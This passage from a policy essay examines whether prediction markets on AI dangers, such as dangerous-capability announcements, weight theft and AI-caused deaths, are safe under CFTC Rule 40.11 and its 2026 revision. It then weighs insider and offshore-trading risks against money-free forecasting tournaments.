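A confidential forecast can still leak through the action it triggers, a problem the NSA's instruction on encryption also had. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. If regulators would pause development 60% of the time when it does and 1% of the time when it doesn't, the rival should raise its estimate to 87% on hearing of a pause, which is as much as it would learn from the testers' published forecast in the earlier example. Regulators could make a pause less informative by also pausing a random 10% of developers for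 inspection. That would hold the rival's estimate to about 39%, but it would also stop a lot of harmless work.

### What Rule 40.11 covers

US law already limits which real-money contracts registered exchanges may offer. A 2010 statute lets the CFTC block an event contract that involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. The statute, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, also lets the agency add similar activities by rule. In 2011 the agency implemented the statute with Rule 40.11, which banned all five categories without defining them or specifically requiring the public-interest finding. The law firm Cahill writes that nearly every attempt to apply the rule has led to a dispute.

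In 2024 the CFTC proposed to treat every contract in the five categories as automatically contrary to the public interest, but it withdrew that plan in February 2026 (Gayed, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, 2026). On 4 December 2026 it approved a new version of Rule 40.11, under which it judges contracts individually. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), the agency still expects to reject the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. The new version takes effect 60 days after its official publication, so the 2011 text remained in force in early December.

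Under the new version, a contract involves one of the five activities only if an event within that activity determines the payout. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the CFTC proposal that preceded the final rule, classifies a contract on whether a politically motivated cyberattack shuts down New York's electricity transmission for more than a day as involving terrorism. It does not classify a contract on whether airports tighten their security screening that way, even if fear of terrorism prompts the change, because a government decision determines the payout.

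By that reasoning, the new rule probably doesn't cover the running example, because a company's announcement about its own model is lawful. The rule clearly covers the contract on a hospital attack, since breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime. The proposal says contracts on specific crimes could encourage people to commit them, and publicity could inspire copycats, which is an attention hazard. It also says people who know about a planned crime should tell the authorities in confidence.

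Whether the rule covers a contract about the theft of a model's weights can depend on the contract's wording. The theft is illegal, so the rule would cover a contract that settles on the theft itself. It might not cover a contract on whether a developer will disclose a theft, like the one on Manifold. Under the proposal, a contract on a fraudster's conviction is acceptable because a court's judgement, rather than the fraud, determines the payout. But a thief who expected the developer to disclose the theft could try to profit from either contract.

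Under the proposal, the CFTC would treat leakage as a reason against a contract if only a few people had useful knowledge of the event and their duties barred them from trading. A biological threshold fits that description well, but in this review the CFTC considers such risks only after deciding that a contract involves one of the five activities. It could add dangerous AI capabilities to that list by a further rule, though it would have to explain how a company's announcement resembles terrorism or crime. Otherwise it would have to rely on the general requirement that exchanges list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. That requirement is a more promising ground for refusing the example contract because a few executives control the announcement.

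Even a contract covered by the rule may trade for months. A review must begin within ten days of listing and can last 90 days. According to the proposal, the CFTC can ask an exchange to suspend trading during the review but cannot require it to. If an exchange listed a contract on 1 April that expired on 30 June, the contract could pay out before the CFTC had to decide.

### Bans and the offshore objection

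Critics want stricter limits. In April 2026 eight US senators, including Jeff Merkley, asked the CFTC to prohibit contracts on elections, war, military action, terrorism and sport. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective (2026) asked for a ban on contracts about military events and a ban on political contracts in which a few people know much more than everyone else. The second ban might cover contracts on a government's decision to restrict an AI model, but it would be harder to apply to contracts on a private company's announcement.

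The CFTC objects that a ban may push trading to offshore exchanges, where US regulators can see less. Under its proposal, that likelihood is a reason to allow a contract, particularly when demand is strong. This favors the contracts with the most money in them, which also offer insiders and saboteurs the largest rewards. The best-documented military leaks happened on Polymarket's offshore exchange, which is evidence both that a US ban has limited reach and that legal trading in the US doesn't bring all the dangerous trading back onshore.

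How much trading would move offshore matters more than whether any would. The engineer in the earlier example gives up a $23,000 profit because she has a 20% chance of getting caught. Suppose a ban closes that market and some of its depth reappears offshore, where her chance of getting caught is only 5% and her expected loss is $15,000. The ban then makes the trade attractive to her if more than about 65% of the depth moves. If half of it moves, she could earn only $11,500 and would still stay out.

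The objection that a ban would push trading offshore looks weak for contracts on AI dangers. A market as small as Kalshi's on a safety pause may disappear if the exchange closes it. But war contracts already attract hundreds of millions of dollars offshore, so banning them would mainly keep registered exchanges from adding to the problem.

### Two questions

The example contract does badly on most of these tests. It mainly provides early news of an announcement that the company will make anyway, and few people's plans depend on getting that news a few days sooner. If nobody prepares, d is zero, and even a tiny rise in attempted attacks makes publication harmful. Trading with real money would also reward employees who leak the date and executives who can influence it.

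A tournament with no money at stake could more safely ask whether any of five leading developers will report crossing a biological capability threshold by the end of the year. It could exclude the developers' staff and publish a median once a quarter without the forecasters' reasons. A health agency could still use the result to plan its budget. A government that needs to know about one particular model should ask the people who tested it, in confidence, whether the model can do the work rather than whether the company will announce it. An exchange that insists on real money should at least ask about the five developers as a group, limit each verified customer to about 1,000 contracts, and ban the developers' contractors as well as their staff.

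An organiser could ask forecasters how many people will die next year in incidents in which an AI system was a substantial cause. No insider knows the answer in advance, and attackers learn nothing about methods from the total. Insurers and governments could use the forecast, and even a 1% cut in damage would justify publication if attempts rose by less than about 1%. Most of the work would be in defining which deaths count. The organiser would have to decide whether to include deaths in self-driving car crashes, suicides after conversations with chatbots, and killings by autonomous weapons, which could outnumber all the other deaths in a year of war.

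Trading for money would bring back some of the danger. If a contract paid $1 when the year's deaths passed 100, and the count stood at 100 in late December, one more death would be worth $1,000 to somebody holding 1,000 contracts. A contract that paid a hundredth of a cent for each death would reduce that to ten cents, although many people would find such payments repellent.

US law might also limit what contracts can cover. The CFTC's proposed rule is lenient towards contracts on general crime rates over long periods, but it treats a broadly worded contract as involving terrorism or war if an act of either could settle it, unless the terms exclude that possibility. If the agency interprets the final rule the same way, an exchange would have to exclude deaths from terrorism and war, which are among the deaths governments most need to forecast.

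A tournament without trading avoids that problem. The organiser could ask forecasters for the probability of fewer than 10 deaths, 10 to 99, 100 to 999, and 1,000 or more, and publish all four answers. A single average would be less useful, because a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths and a certainty of 100 deaths have the same average but call for very different preparations. The organiser could also separate accidents from deliberate attacks, since different agencies deal with them. Dividing the attacks by method would give those agencies more help, but attackers could also read the resulting ranking of methods.
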